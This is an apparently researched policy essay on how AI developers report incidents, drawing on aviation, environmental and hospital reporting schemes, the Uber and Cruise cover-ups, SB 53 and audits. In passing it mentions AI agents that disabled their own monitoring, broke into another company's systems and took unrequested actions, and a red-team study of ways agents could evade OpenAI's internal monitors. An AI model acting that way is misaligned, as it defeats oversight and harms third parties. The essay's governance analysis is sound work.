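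Dividing reports by exposure corrects for a laboratory's size. If Laboratory A filed 80 reports over 10 million agent tasks and Laboratory B filed 40 over 1 million, their rates were 8 and 40 reports per million tasks. But a regulator needs to choose a unit of exposure that tracks the danger. Barnett counts flights instead of miles because only one of the 15 fatal accidents on American domestic jets from 1987 to 2006 began at cruising altitude. Hours of use could mislead in the same way for AI agents, since ten minutes with an administrator's password may be riskier than a day of answering customers' questions. For some AI systems, nobody has good exposure figures. Abraham and colleagues could use miles driven for self-driving cars, but for deepfakes they had to estimate use from the popularity of software projects online.

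Outcomes that a developer can't hide provide another check, such as a break-in that the victim might detect or a stolen model that strangers can download. If these events become more common while the developer's reports fall, its reporting has probably got worse. But they are rare, so a period without any proves little. A developer that averages one such event a year has a 37% chance of having none in a given year.

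An independent random sample comes closest to solving the problem, because it measures the reporting rate. Suppose reviewers search a sample of each laboratory's logs until they have found 50 incidents, and find that Laboratory A reported 40 of its 50 and Laboratory B reported five. Laboratory A's 80 reports would then give an estimated total of 100 incidents (80 ÷ 0.8), and Laboratory B's 40 reports a total of 400 (40 ÷ 0.1). The plausible ranges are wide, roughly 90 to 120 for A and 180 to 1,200 for B, but they don't overlap, so the authority could tell which laboratory had more incidents. Where a random sample is impossible, capture-recapture can sometimes give a rougher estimate.

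A cheaper option is an anonymous staff survey, which could ask engineers each year whether they saw an incident in the past month and whether they reported one. If the share who saw one stayed at 20% while the share who reported one rose from 8% to 12%, an increase in reports would probably reflect greater willingness to report. Changes within a company are more informative than a single year's answers, because staff at different companies may understand "incident" differently. However, engineers who distrust their employer may not believe the survey is anonymous.

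### Ranking companies by their reports

A league table that rewarded low report counts would rank Laboratory A below Laboratory B. Laboratory A could overtake Laboratory B by cutting its reporting rate from 80% to 30%, which would reduce its reports to 30 without preventing any incidents. American nursing homes that leave falls out of their reports already improve their published fall rates this way. A table that rewarded high counts would be no better, because companies could climb it by reporting trivia.

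Publishing figures by name doesn't always stop people from reporting incidents. England's patient safety agency began putting incident reports from every trust online, by name, in March 2009, according to Digital Health's *Report shows flaws in safety reporting* (2009). Staff still filed more than a million reports in 2013. But NHS hospitals compete for customers much less than AI developers do, so developers may have more reason to worry about ranking badly.

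Ranking companies by harm instead of by number of reports keeps candour from affecting the order, but chance can still affect it. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* ranked eight American airlines by passengers' risk of death in each of three overlapping decades. A different airline ranked safest each time, and each of the three was in the bottom half in the other two periods.

### California's first annual summary

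California's Office of Emergency Services is due to send its first summary of critical safety incidents to the legislature and the governor on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary must cover the incidents the office has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

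The summary could show whether developers have filed any reports, which officials did not say at the August hearing. It could also break the incidents down by the four kinds in the law and count those that involved internal use of a model. Since the form includes the date of the incident, the office could work out how long developers took to report. But the law doesn't require any of these breakdowns, so the office might publish little more than a total. Because there are so few developers, it may also have to keep descriptions vague to avoid identifying one.

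Readers won't be able to use the summary to calculate a reporting rate or compare developers. The summary may not include the best-known events of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover. The total could include reports from the public, if officials have reviewed any, so the office should count those separately.

A total of zero would be especially easy to misread, because it can be more likely when there are more incidents and each is less likely to be reported. If ten reportable incidents had happened and each had a 10% chance of being reported to the state, there would be a 35% chance of no reports (0.9¹⁰). With two incidents and an 80% chance of each being reported, the chance of no reports would be 4% (0.2²).

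The office could make the summary more useful by stating how many developers the law covers and how many of them filed no reports. The *Quarterly Data Summary* (2009) from England's National Patient Safety Agency did this for health organisations, reporting that 22 of them, or 6%, had filed none in the first three months of that year. California could publish the same figures without naming any developer, but it would first have to determine which developers meet the law's thresholds.

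Comparisons between years will need care too. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California dated 18 November, reports that the state has set out next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. If California also widens the definition of a critical safety incident, the total could jump without any change in how AI systems behave. To account for this, the office could count incidents under both the old and new definitions for a year.

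## Confidentiality, immunity and safe harbours

California has to anonymise its summary, and SB 53 also exempts the underlying reports from the state's public records law. Confidentiality is one of several protections that governments offer to reduce the risks of reporting candidly. Many of these protections are *safe harbours*, rules that spare a party a stated legal consequence if it meets stated conditions, such as reporting promptly. Such protections have worked well for pilots and air traffic controllers, but less well for hospitals and companies. AI developers currently get little beyond confidentiality.

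### What each protection removes

In the earlier invented example, reporting an incident cost a developer $50 million, while silence cost it $10.2 million on average, given a 20% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine. Suppose the $50 million consists of $30 million in damages to victims, another $5 million because the report's admissions strengthen their cases, and $15 million in lost customers. Each protection removes a different part:

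| Protection for developers that report | What it removes | Remaining cost of reporting | Who gives something up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Most of the cost, while the secret holds | Depends on leaks and outside discovery | Victims who never learn of the harm, and customers |
| Evidentiary privilege | The extra $5 million | $45 million | Victims, who must prove their case from other records |
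| Penalty waiver | The regulator's penalty for the incident (none in this example) | $50 million | The state, which loses a deterrent |
| Immunity from liability | All $35 million in damages | $15 million | Victims, who bear their own losses |

None of the last three makes reporting cheaper than silence. The privilege lowers the detection probability at which the developer would report from 98% to 88%. Immunity from every lawsuit would lower it to 29%, which is still too high for this developer because losing customers would cost it more than staying silent. Confidentiality alone can be enough to make the developer report, but mainly for incidents that only an audit would uncover.

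A penalty waiver does nothing to encourage reporting under SB 53, because the law does not fine a developer for having an incident. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace, by contrast, mainly fears a fine or a suspended licence, so waiving the regulator's penalty removes most of the reason not to report.

### Near-collisions and NASA

In 1968 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a study of near-collisions and temporarily promised not to punish people who reported them. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the FAA withdrew the promise after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the study collapsed for lack of useful material. An FAA circular gives a different date for when the immunity ended. Eisenbraun gives no counts and relies on congressional testimony from aviation groups, which were then fighting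 to keep a later waiver. The episode is consistent with immunity encouraging reporting, but it cannot show by how much.

The study also left pilots suspicious of the FAA, because many believed it had manipulated or omitted their data. A crash that killed 92 people in December 1974 renewed interest in collecting reports, and the FAA started a broader programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it, although the FAA again offered to waive penalties. Linda Connell, a later director of the reporting system, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association that the pilots' union had said to the FAA, "you cannot be the recipient of the information".

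The FAA therefore transferred the job of receiving reports to the space agency NASA in April 1976. NASA studied human error in flying and had no power to punish anyone. The number of reports rose about tenfold. Eisenbraun links the rise to the immunity, but the FAA's own programme had also offered a waiver, so the change of recipient probably explains more of the increase.

NASA's staff protected people who filed reports by removing their names. If an analyst needed more detail, they telephoned the person first. Staff then tore off the strip with the name on it, returned it as proof of filing, and destroyed the original form within 45 days. They passed on reports with names attached only if these concerned a crime or an accident. Aviation organisations also persuaded the system's designers to leave airlines' names and aircraft models out of the database, which gave the companies some protection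 too.

The system received more than 5,000 reports a year, while its designers had expected 2,000. About 70% concerned human error. One pilot reported receiving permission to descend to 3,500 feet while approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night, then learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

### The price of the waiver

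Under the original waiver, the FAA could not discipline anyone involved in an incident if one of them reported it within five days, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

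Bond also reported that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had to drop another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the waiver. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, answered that 28% of the dropped cases had failed only because the agency had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. Even without those cases, the waiver would have stopped about 84 actions, a substantial loss of enforcement.

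The two sides compromised. Since 1979 the waiver has protected only the person who files the report. That person must prove they filed within ten days and, in the 1979 version, must have had no earlier violation on record. The FAA still finishes its investigation and can record a violation, but it does not fine the pilot or suspend their licence.

Reporting grew under the narrower waiver, although aviation groups had feared that weaker protection would reduce it. The number of reports rose to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and to 94,302 in 2017, according to AOPA. More flying and easier filing probably explain some of the growth, but the change clearly did not ruin the system. AOPA adds that about 42% of reports involve no broken rule, so the people who file them gain nothing from the waiver.

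The waiver may also weaken deterrence less in aviation than it would elsewhere, because pilots who fly carelessly endanger themselves and so have a strong reason to avoid a collision even without the threat of a fine. The executives of an AI developer have less of this incentive, since they are rarely among the people its agents might harm.

### Denmark's compulsory version

Danish air traffic controllers seldom reported their mistakes before 2001, because they risked punishment and exposure in the press. A law passed that year required aviation staff to report and protected them if they did so within 72 hours. It made reports strictly confidential, allowed fines for failing to report, and excluded accidents, sabotage and gross negligence from the protection. Naviair, the state's air traffic control company, received about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before, according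 to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair.

The sixty-fold rise in reports is far too large to be chance. But the law made failing to report punishable at the same time as it protected controllers who reported, so we can't tell from the figures which change mattered more. The new system probably also collected many minor events that nobody had been expected to report before, so the rise doesn't mean that controllers had been hiding 98% of serious incidents.

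The American and Danish figures are about individuals. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes how the idea has been extended to reporting inside companies, with the FAA giving limited immunity to pilots who tell their own airline about mistakes. An AI developer could set up a similar reporting channel, but the government could not so easily offer a similar incentive, because the developer's engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend and usually fear their employer most.

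### Where protection did less than hoped

Companies that audited themselves for pollution worried, as AI developers do, that their findings would become evidence against them. In 1993, Oregon passed the first state law to keep such audits out of court. About half of the states followed with a privilege, immunity from penalties, or both. The EPA opposed these laws, and because a state can't stop the federal government from enforcing federal law, a company protected by its state could still face a federal case over the same pollution.

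Guerrero and Innes's pollution study is the best evidence that such laws affect companies, and it favours limited protection over sweeping immunity. The evidence is indirect, though, because pollution could fall without companies reporting more of their violations.

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 to protect hospitals that share their analyses of errors. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, a specialist body that studies errors from many hospitals. Courts generally can't order anyone to hand over that analysis. Participation is voluntary, and the protection doesn't cover ordinary medical records or information that a hospital keeps for another purpose.

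The last exception led to litigation. State laws already required hospitals to keep or file many incident reports, and hospitals argued that these reports became privileged once entered into the new system. The supreme courts of Kentucky in 2014 and Florida in 2017 disagreed. A hospital's lawyers could no longer be sure that a candid document would stay out of court, the assurance the Act was meant to provide.

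The Act's detailed rules took effect in January 2009, between two federal reviews of hospital records from October 2008 and October 2018. Hospitals did better in the second review, but the reviews counted different kinds of record, so they can't show whether the Act caused the improvement. A privilege would probably not help much if the main problem is that staff don't recognise an event as reportable.

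Most American states have passed apology laws, which stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. Most of these laws cover only expressions of sympathy, but some also cover an admission of fault. Supporters hoped that doctors would speak more freely and that patients who heard an apology would be less inclined to sue.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested this with claims data from a national malpractice insurer. Apology laws increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly operate, but had no substantial effect on either for surgeons. One explanation is that patients whose surgery goes wrong usually suspect a mistake already, while patients whose doctor missed a diagnosis may have no idea until the doctor apologises.

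A privilege for AI incident reports could fail in the same way, because a public report would still alert victims, who could then look for other evidence. Apology laws also give patients no reason to accept the apology, unlike the programme at Michigan's hospitals, which offered patients compensation along with the admission.

### What American law offers AI developers

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but this only partly reduces publicity because the Office of Emergency Services can still share the reports with other agencies. The office must first consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. SB 53 does not prevent a report from being used in court or reduce the penalty for a developer that admits breaking its own safety framework.

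The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in sectors such as energy and banking to report substantial cyberattacks within 72 hours. It exempts the reports from public records laws and keeps both the reports and drafts written solely to prepare them out of evidence. Regulators generally can't base an enforcement action on information they obtained only from a report. Filing a report doesn't waive a company's attorney–client privilege.

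Victims can still sue over the attack itself. Suppose a company wrote in its report that it had known about the flaw since March. A victim's lawyer could not show the report to a jury, but could question the engineer who found the flaw and demand the company's emails from March. This seems fair, because the victim loses only evidence that would not have existed without the reporting duty.

These protections have not been properly tested. The reporting duty depends on a final rule, and the federal cybersecurity agency missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing it. A 2015 law protects companies that voluntarily share technical signs of an attack, but Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it only temporarily in November. A company's lawyers will hesitate to recommend candour if the protection might expire before the next incident.

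The US government is preparing a process for reporting AI incidents. An Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice version failed to load, and Anthropic reported this to the government (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The White House's new AI task force then announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately. In October it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Michael will have to decide who may see the reports and how the recipients may use them. Developers are likely to send much less detail if every report can go straight to the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating two developers.

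### The industry's own scheme

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, proposed a private reporting scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the first draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a precedent and promises confidential reporting of incidents and near misses, with analysis focused on learning instead of blame. SAFE would look for failures that recur at several companies and publish recommended defences, perhaps with reusable tests and detection rules.

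Members would have to report when an AI system enters another organisation's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). A member would have to report even if it believed its agent was working in a simulation. SAFE's triggers would clearly have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and in this respect they are broader than California's.

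SAFE has no formal safe harbour. It can promise not to publish a member's report, but a private promise does not override a court order or a subpoena. Members would also have to preserve prompts, records of the agents' actions, and the credentials they used. Investigators need this evidence, but a plaintiff would also ask for it. A member could therefore be worse off in court than a rival that had not joined and had kept fewer records.

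Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Cybersecurity firms do exchange information about attackers, but a company that reports an attack on itself is usually presenting itself as a victim, while a developer that reports a runaway agent is admitting that it lost control. Joining a draft scheme is also weak evidence that a company would file an embarrassing report. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose incidents prompted the proposal, were not members of the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive covered it.

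SAFE also lacks an equivalent of NASA. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, points out in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that participating organisations would run the exchange, while governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina once filed a report with NASA after a garbled radio call led him to clip restricted airspace. He trusted NASA because it had no commercial stake and no power to punish him. He recommends that SAFE keep reports confidential and publish the lessons by default, and that the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

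A reader replied that aviation has another advantage, because air traffic controllers can see many incidents on radar whether or not the pilot reports them. A pilot who knows that a controller saw the mistake has a strong reason to file for immunity, while a developer whose agent misbehaves on internal servers may be confident that nobody saw it. In terms of the economic models, aviation combined a lower penalty for reporting with a fairly high probability of detection, and SAFE would raise that probability very little.

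SAFE would leave existing legal duties in place. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body set up by leading developers, likewise warns against treating information sharing and incident reporting as interchangeable. A developer might tell SAFE within days how an agent escaped so that others could block the same route, and separately tell the state what harm it did. Lawyers would insist on checking each account against the other, which could slow down both.

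### Buying protection with a late or empty report

Bond's objection to the aviation waiver is stronger for companies. If reporting brings immunity, a company can behave carelessly and file a report whenever something goes wrong. It can also delay filing until a journalist makes contact, or file a short report that reveals nothing. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting framework, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports. Both proposals would need conditions that rule out such tactics.

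The EPA's audit policy is a useful model because it applies to companies. A company must normally disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. It must come forward before the agency or someone else would have found the violation. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious actual harm. A company that meets every condition avoids the punitive part of the fine, but it may still have to pay back what it saved by breaking the rule, so it shouldn't profit from the violation.

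Requiring prompt reports deals with lateness only if protection ends or shrinks once someone else finds the incident. But removing all protection once a victim knows would go too far. When OpenAI identified itself in July, Hugging Face already had evidence against it, but only OpenAI had the records that explained what its agents had done and why. Reduced protection would still have been worth offering in exchange for those records.

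Completeness is harder to enforce. A penalty waiver could be limited to the facts that the company discloses, which would give the company a reason to disclose all of them. If the developer in the earlier example reported only that "an internal tool was briefly unavailable", it would get no protection for the stolen password or for the warning it had received in March.

The same rule would be dangerous if applied to evidence in court. If a report protected every fact it mentioned, lawyers would put all the damaging facts into it to keep them from victims. An evidentiary privilege should therefore cover the report but not the logs and emails, while a penalty waiver should depend on what the report contains. Lawmakers who call both protections "immunity" risk getting one of them wrong.

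Someone also has to be able to recognise reports that contain little useful information. GovAI recommends that regulators require developers to preserve specified data and that independent investigators examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it records what the agent did. An investigator could check a sample of reports against those records and withdraw protection from companies that left out something important.

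Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. If, for illustration, a developer deposited $20 million and recovered $4 million a year, it would still have $16 million at stake in the second year, so it would hesitate to send in an empty report. But the deposit might also discourage it from joining, and would deter bad faith only if the scheme had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

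A repair condition stops a company from repeatedly claiming protection for the same fault. Changing an exposed password is easy to verify. But there may be no known way yet to stop a model from looking for passwords, so the law would have to accept interim measures, such as limiting what the model can access. If it required a permanent fix, developers whose problems are least understood would get no protection, although others would probably learn the most from their reports.

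Almost every scheme excludes reckless conduct from protection, and most people would object to one that didn't. But the exclusion leaves companies unprotected in some of the cases they fear most. OpenAI could say that it fixed the flaws it knew of before resuming its cybersecurity tests in July, and a prosecutor could still call the decision to resume reckless. A company in that position can't know in advance whether a safe harbour will cover it. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by letting an official other than the enforcer give an early ruling, but it can't remove the uncertainty without also protecting companies that were in fact reckless.

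### Immunity for something other than reporting

Some proposed safe harbours do not protect incident reports. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from certain civil lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish documentation about the model's abilities, limits and instructions, and keep it up to date, including with newly discovered kinds of failure. The bill's protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

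This immunity covers the underlying harm, so a patient injured because a doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis would have to seek compensation from the doctor. The duty to publish new failures could produce useful warnings, but a developer could qualify for immunity without reporting a particular incident to an authority. The bill would not protect a developer whose own agents had attacked another company, because no professional was using them on a client's behalf.

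Another kind of rule lets compliance with one law count as compliance with a second. SB 53 allows California's emergency office to designate a federal law whose incident reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose to follow that law would satisfy California's reporting duty, but failing to meet the federal standard would also violate California's law. This saves companies from filing twice, but it doesn't reduce the legal risk created by a report's contents, so it gives a developer that fears lawsuits no reason to be more candid. If the designated law sent reports only to the federal government, California might also no longer receive them.

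### Protecting outsiders who find faults

People outside a company also take legal risks when they look for faults in its AI products. ARVA, a group that works on AI vulnerabilities, notes in support of an open letter on the subject that developers can suspend researchers' accounts or sue them for violating the terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue over good-faith safety research and not to suspend the accounts of people doing it. Protection from suspension matters because a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will give dangerous instructions looks much like a user who wants them.

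*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adds proposals for a standard flaw-reporting form, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to pass reports to every developer that might be affected. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other models, but a researcher who finds it may not know whom to tell.

This kind of safe harbour raises the chance that someone else will find the problem first, but it does not reduce what a developer loses by reporting. In the example at the start of this section, a developer immune from lawsuits would still hide an incident with a 20% chance of discovery, but would report it if outside research raised that chance to 30%. The effect would be largest for products that anyone can use. Outside researchers could not have found the agent that switched off its own monitoring, because it worked only on its developer's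 servers.

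## Audits, whistleblowers and other checks on silence

Outside researchers can't see an agent switch off its monitoring on its developer's own servers, but an auditor who reads the logs might find out, and an engineer might tell the authorities. Either possibility raises the chance of detection, which can change whether the company reports the incident even if the fine stays the same.

### What a second source is worth

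Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's only risk in staying silent is a 5% chance that an employee tells the authority. As in the earlier examples, publicity would cost the developer $50 million, the fine for failing to report is $1 million, and a confidential report has a 10% chance of leaking. Silence then costs $2.55 million on average (0.05 × $51 million) and reporting costs $5 million on average (0.10 × $50 million), so the developer stays silent.

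Now the state sends an auditor who has a 10% chance of finding the incident. The chance that the employee or the auditor reveals it rises to 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9). The expected cost of silence is now about $7.4 million, so the developer reports. To get the developer to report without the auditor, the state would have to raise the fine from $1 million to $50 million.

This calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, but they are not if the auditor and the engineer both rely on the developer's alerts.

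### Do inspections bring confessions?

The best evidence comes from the EPA's audit policy for companies that disclose their own violations. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003, according to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008). In a separate study, the same researchers found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced more inspections and enforcement. Recent inspections may well lead managers to expect another visit, but inspectors also tend to visit facilities with poor records, which have more to disclose.

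*Corporate self-policing and the environment* (Stretesky, 2006) compared all 551 companies that disclosed violations over two years with 551 that had broken environmental law without disclosing it. It found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made companies more likely to disclose. However, someone had discovered the second group's violations, so many of those companies had probably been inspected too, which would make any effect of inspections hard to see.

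Toffel and Short then asked whether companies that confess go on to behave better. They matched facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the two previous years. The sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They measured accidental releases of toxic chemicals, for instance from a ruptured tank, and inspections under the Clean Air Act:

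| Facilities that disclosed | Accidental releases, compared with matched facilities | Inspections, compared with matched facilities |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| With a clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| With recent violations | 7% fewer (could be chance) | No clear change |

The 20% fall is about 0.35 fewer releases a year per facility, from an average of 1.7. The published article, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also reports that companies that disclosed complied better with the law, and concludes that they deserved the lighter scrutiny.

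An important weakness is that the figures on releases come from a federal inventory that the facilities fill in themselves. A facility that became worse at recording its spills would therefore appear cleaner, and fewer inspectors would have been there to notice.

The inspection figures are more reassuring for companies that fear a report will trigger an inspection. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag", but on average inspections fell after a company disclosed a violation. An AI regulator could publish similar figures to reassure developers, but it would have to watch for companies that disclose minor problems to avoid scrutiny. In *Big field, small potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the EPA's own cases were more likely than company disclosures to concern emissions.

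### Uber's breach

In November 2016, hackers emailed Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber, to say they had stolen its users' data and wanted money. They had records on about 57 million people. Ten days earlier, Sullivan had testified to the FTC, which was investigating Uber's security because the company had disclosed a much smaller breach from 2014.

Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

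Uber's new managers began to investigate in autumn 2017. Sullivan lied to the new chief executive and to outside lawyers, but the managers worked out what had happened and disclosed it that November, after a year of secrecy. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and taking active steps to hide it. He was sentenced to three years' probation, the blogger Dissent notes in *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025). A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), in an opinion by Judge McKeown, and refused to rehear the case in November 2025.

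Sullivan was charged only with covering up the breach, which outside hackers had carried out. Sidley's *White Collar* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, describes him as apparently the first executive prosecuted over the response to a breach committed by criminals. Uber's silence also harmed Lynda.com, because the hackers went on to break into it and tried to ransom its data.

One conviction depended on an open federal investigation and the other on active concealment, so an executive who simply files nothing under SB 53 might not have committed either crime. But executives at OpenAI or Anthropic could face personal charges if they hid an incident from the FTC's current investigation, and that might worry them more than a $1 million fine on the company.

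### Cruise's missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, but failed to disclose key details (Claims Journal, 2024), including the dragging.

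NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. The Justice Department then charged the company with providing a false record to obstruct an investigation. Cruise admitted doing so and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends prosecution as long as the company keeps to agreed terms.

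Those fines were small compared with Cruise's other losses. California suspended its driverless licence, its leaders left, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024). Nobody can say how much of this would have followed from the crash alone. But another driver had caused the first collision, so a full report would have given Cruise a partial defence. Cruise left out what its own car alone had caused, which was also the detail other manufacturers could have learned most from.

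### The cover-ups nobody hears about

In both cases, concealment brought penalties that the original event would not have. Because successful cover-ups stay hidden, these two failures could have come from four attempts or four hundred, so a lawyer can't conclude from them that cover-ups usually fail.

The known cases were also unusually easy to discover. The hackers and several of Sullivan's staff knew about the breach, and the robotaxi dragged its victim along a city street. An agent that misbehaves on its developer's servers may have no more than one human witness.

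### Victims and members of the public

Victims can use the public reporting channel in the California Legislature's *SB 53* only if they notice an incident. Nobody spotted the agents' edits to the German wiki for months. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers but did not at first know whose model was responsible. An official who received several reports of unattributed attacks might connect them, which is a good reason to accept reports from victims who cannot name a developer.

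### What an engineer may tell the state

Employees are better placed to reveal incidents that their employer hasn't reported. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who tells a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident. Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents are also protected if they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

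In the earlier example of the warehouse agent that broke a worker's arm, any of the developer's engineers could therefore tell the state if the company filed nothing. In the example of the stolen model weights, the developer breaks no reporting rule by staying silent if nobody has come to harm, so an ordinary engineer has no missing report to complain about. A member of the safety staff would be protected only if they reasonably believed that the theft created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, a term with a high threshold. Staff therefore have less protection when they disclose incidents that the reporting duty doesn't cover.

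Earlier drafts also covered contractors, board members and company officers, but amendments in early September 2025 removed them, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The newspaper adds that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrower rule, saying companies had real concerns about trade secrets and about insiders using the protections unfairly. Those concerns could justify limits on what a whistleblower may publish, but they are a weaker reason to deny protection to a contractor who tells the attorney general in confidence.

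Junior staff keep their general right to report violations, so the newspaper goes too far when it describes SB 53 as excluding thousands of them. But it is right that other laws are broader. New York relies on an existing state law that protects employees who reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that such a danger can mean significant harm to a single person.

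The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is small for a large developer. California's labour commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of SB 53's maximum penalty for a missed report. The Institute for Law & AI expects a whistleblower's own lawsuit to be the stronger deterrent, since it could bring damages and a court order. Tech Policy Press objects that the statute lacks compensatory and punitive damages and that its ambiguities will make litigation long and expensive. Employees may have to decide whether to speak up before the courts settle these questions.

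The engineer may also have far more than a salary at stake. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that staff could lose all their equity in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 53 protects pay and benefits but does not mention clawing back equity.

Some of the law's effects on companies are more promising. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it and brief the board every quarter, which makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. An employer that has filed a report also has a reason to tell its staff, because an employee who thinks it hasn't might go to the attorney general. Anonymity is the weak point, since an employer can probably guess who complained if only 12 people work on a problem, and the law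 does not expressly forbid it from trying to identify them.

### Auditors and resident evaluators

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). However, an auditor may not find any particular incident.

Suppose an auditor reads a random 2% of a developer's agent runs and recognises every incident in them. An incident confined to one run has a 2% chance of discovery, while a fault that appears in 100 separate runs has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Such audits would therefore encourage developers to report recurring faults but add little pressure to report a single dramatic escape. An auditor who also read the on-call tickets and interviewed the engineers would catch more of these isolated incidents. An auditor who checked only that the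 company had a written reporting procedure would hardly affect the company's decision to report.

Two developers have voluntarily given outside evaluators access to their work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

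Earlier work at OpenAI suggests that such access can uncover weaknesses in a company's oversight. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that watches OpenAI's internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid that system. It also identifies a gap that no incident report would have revealed. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error.

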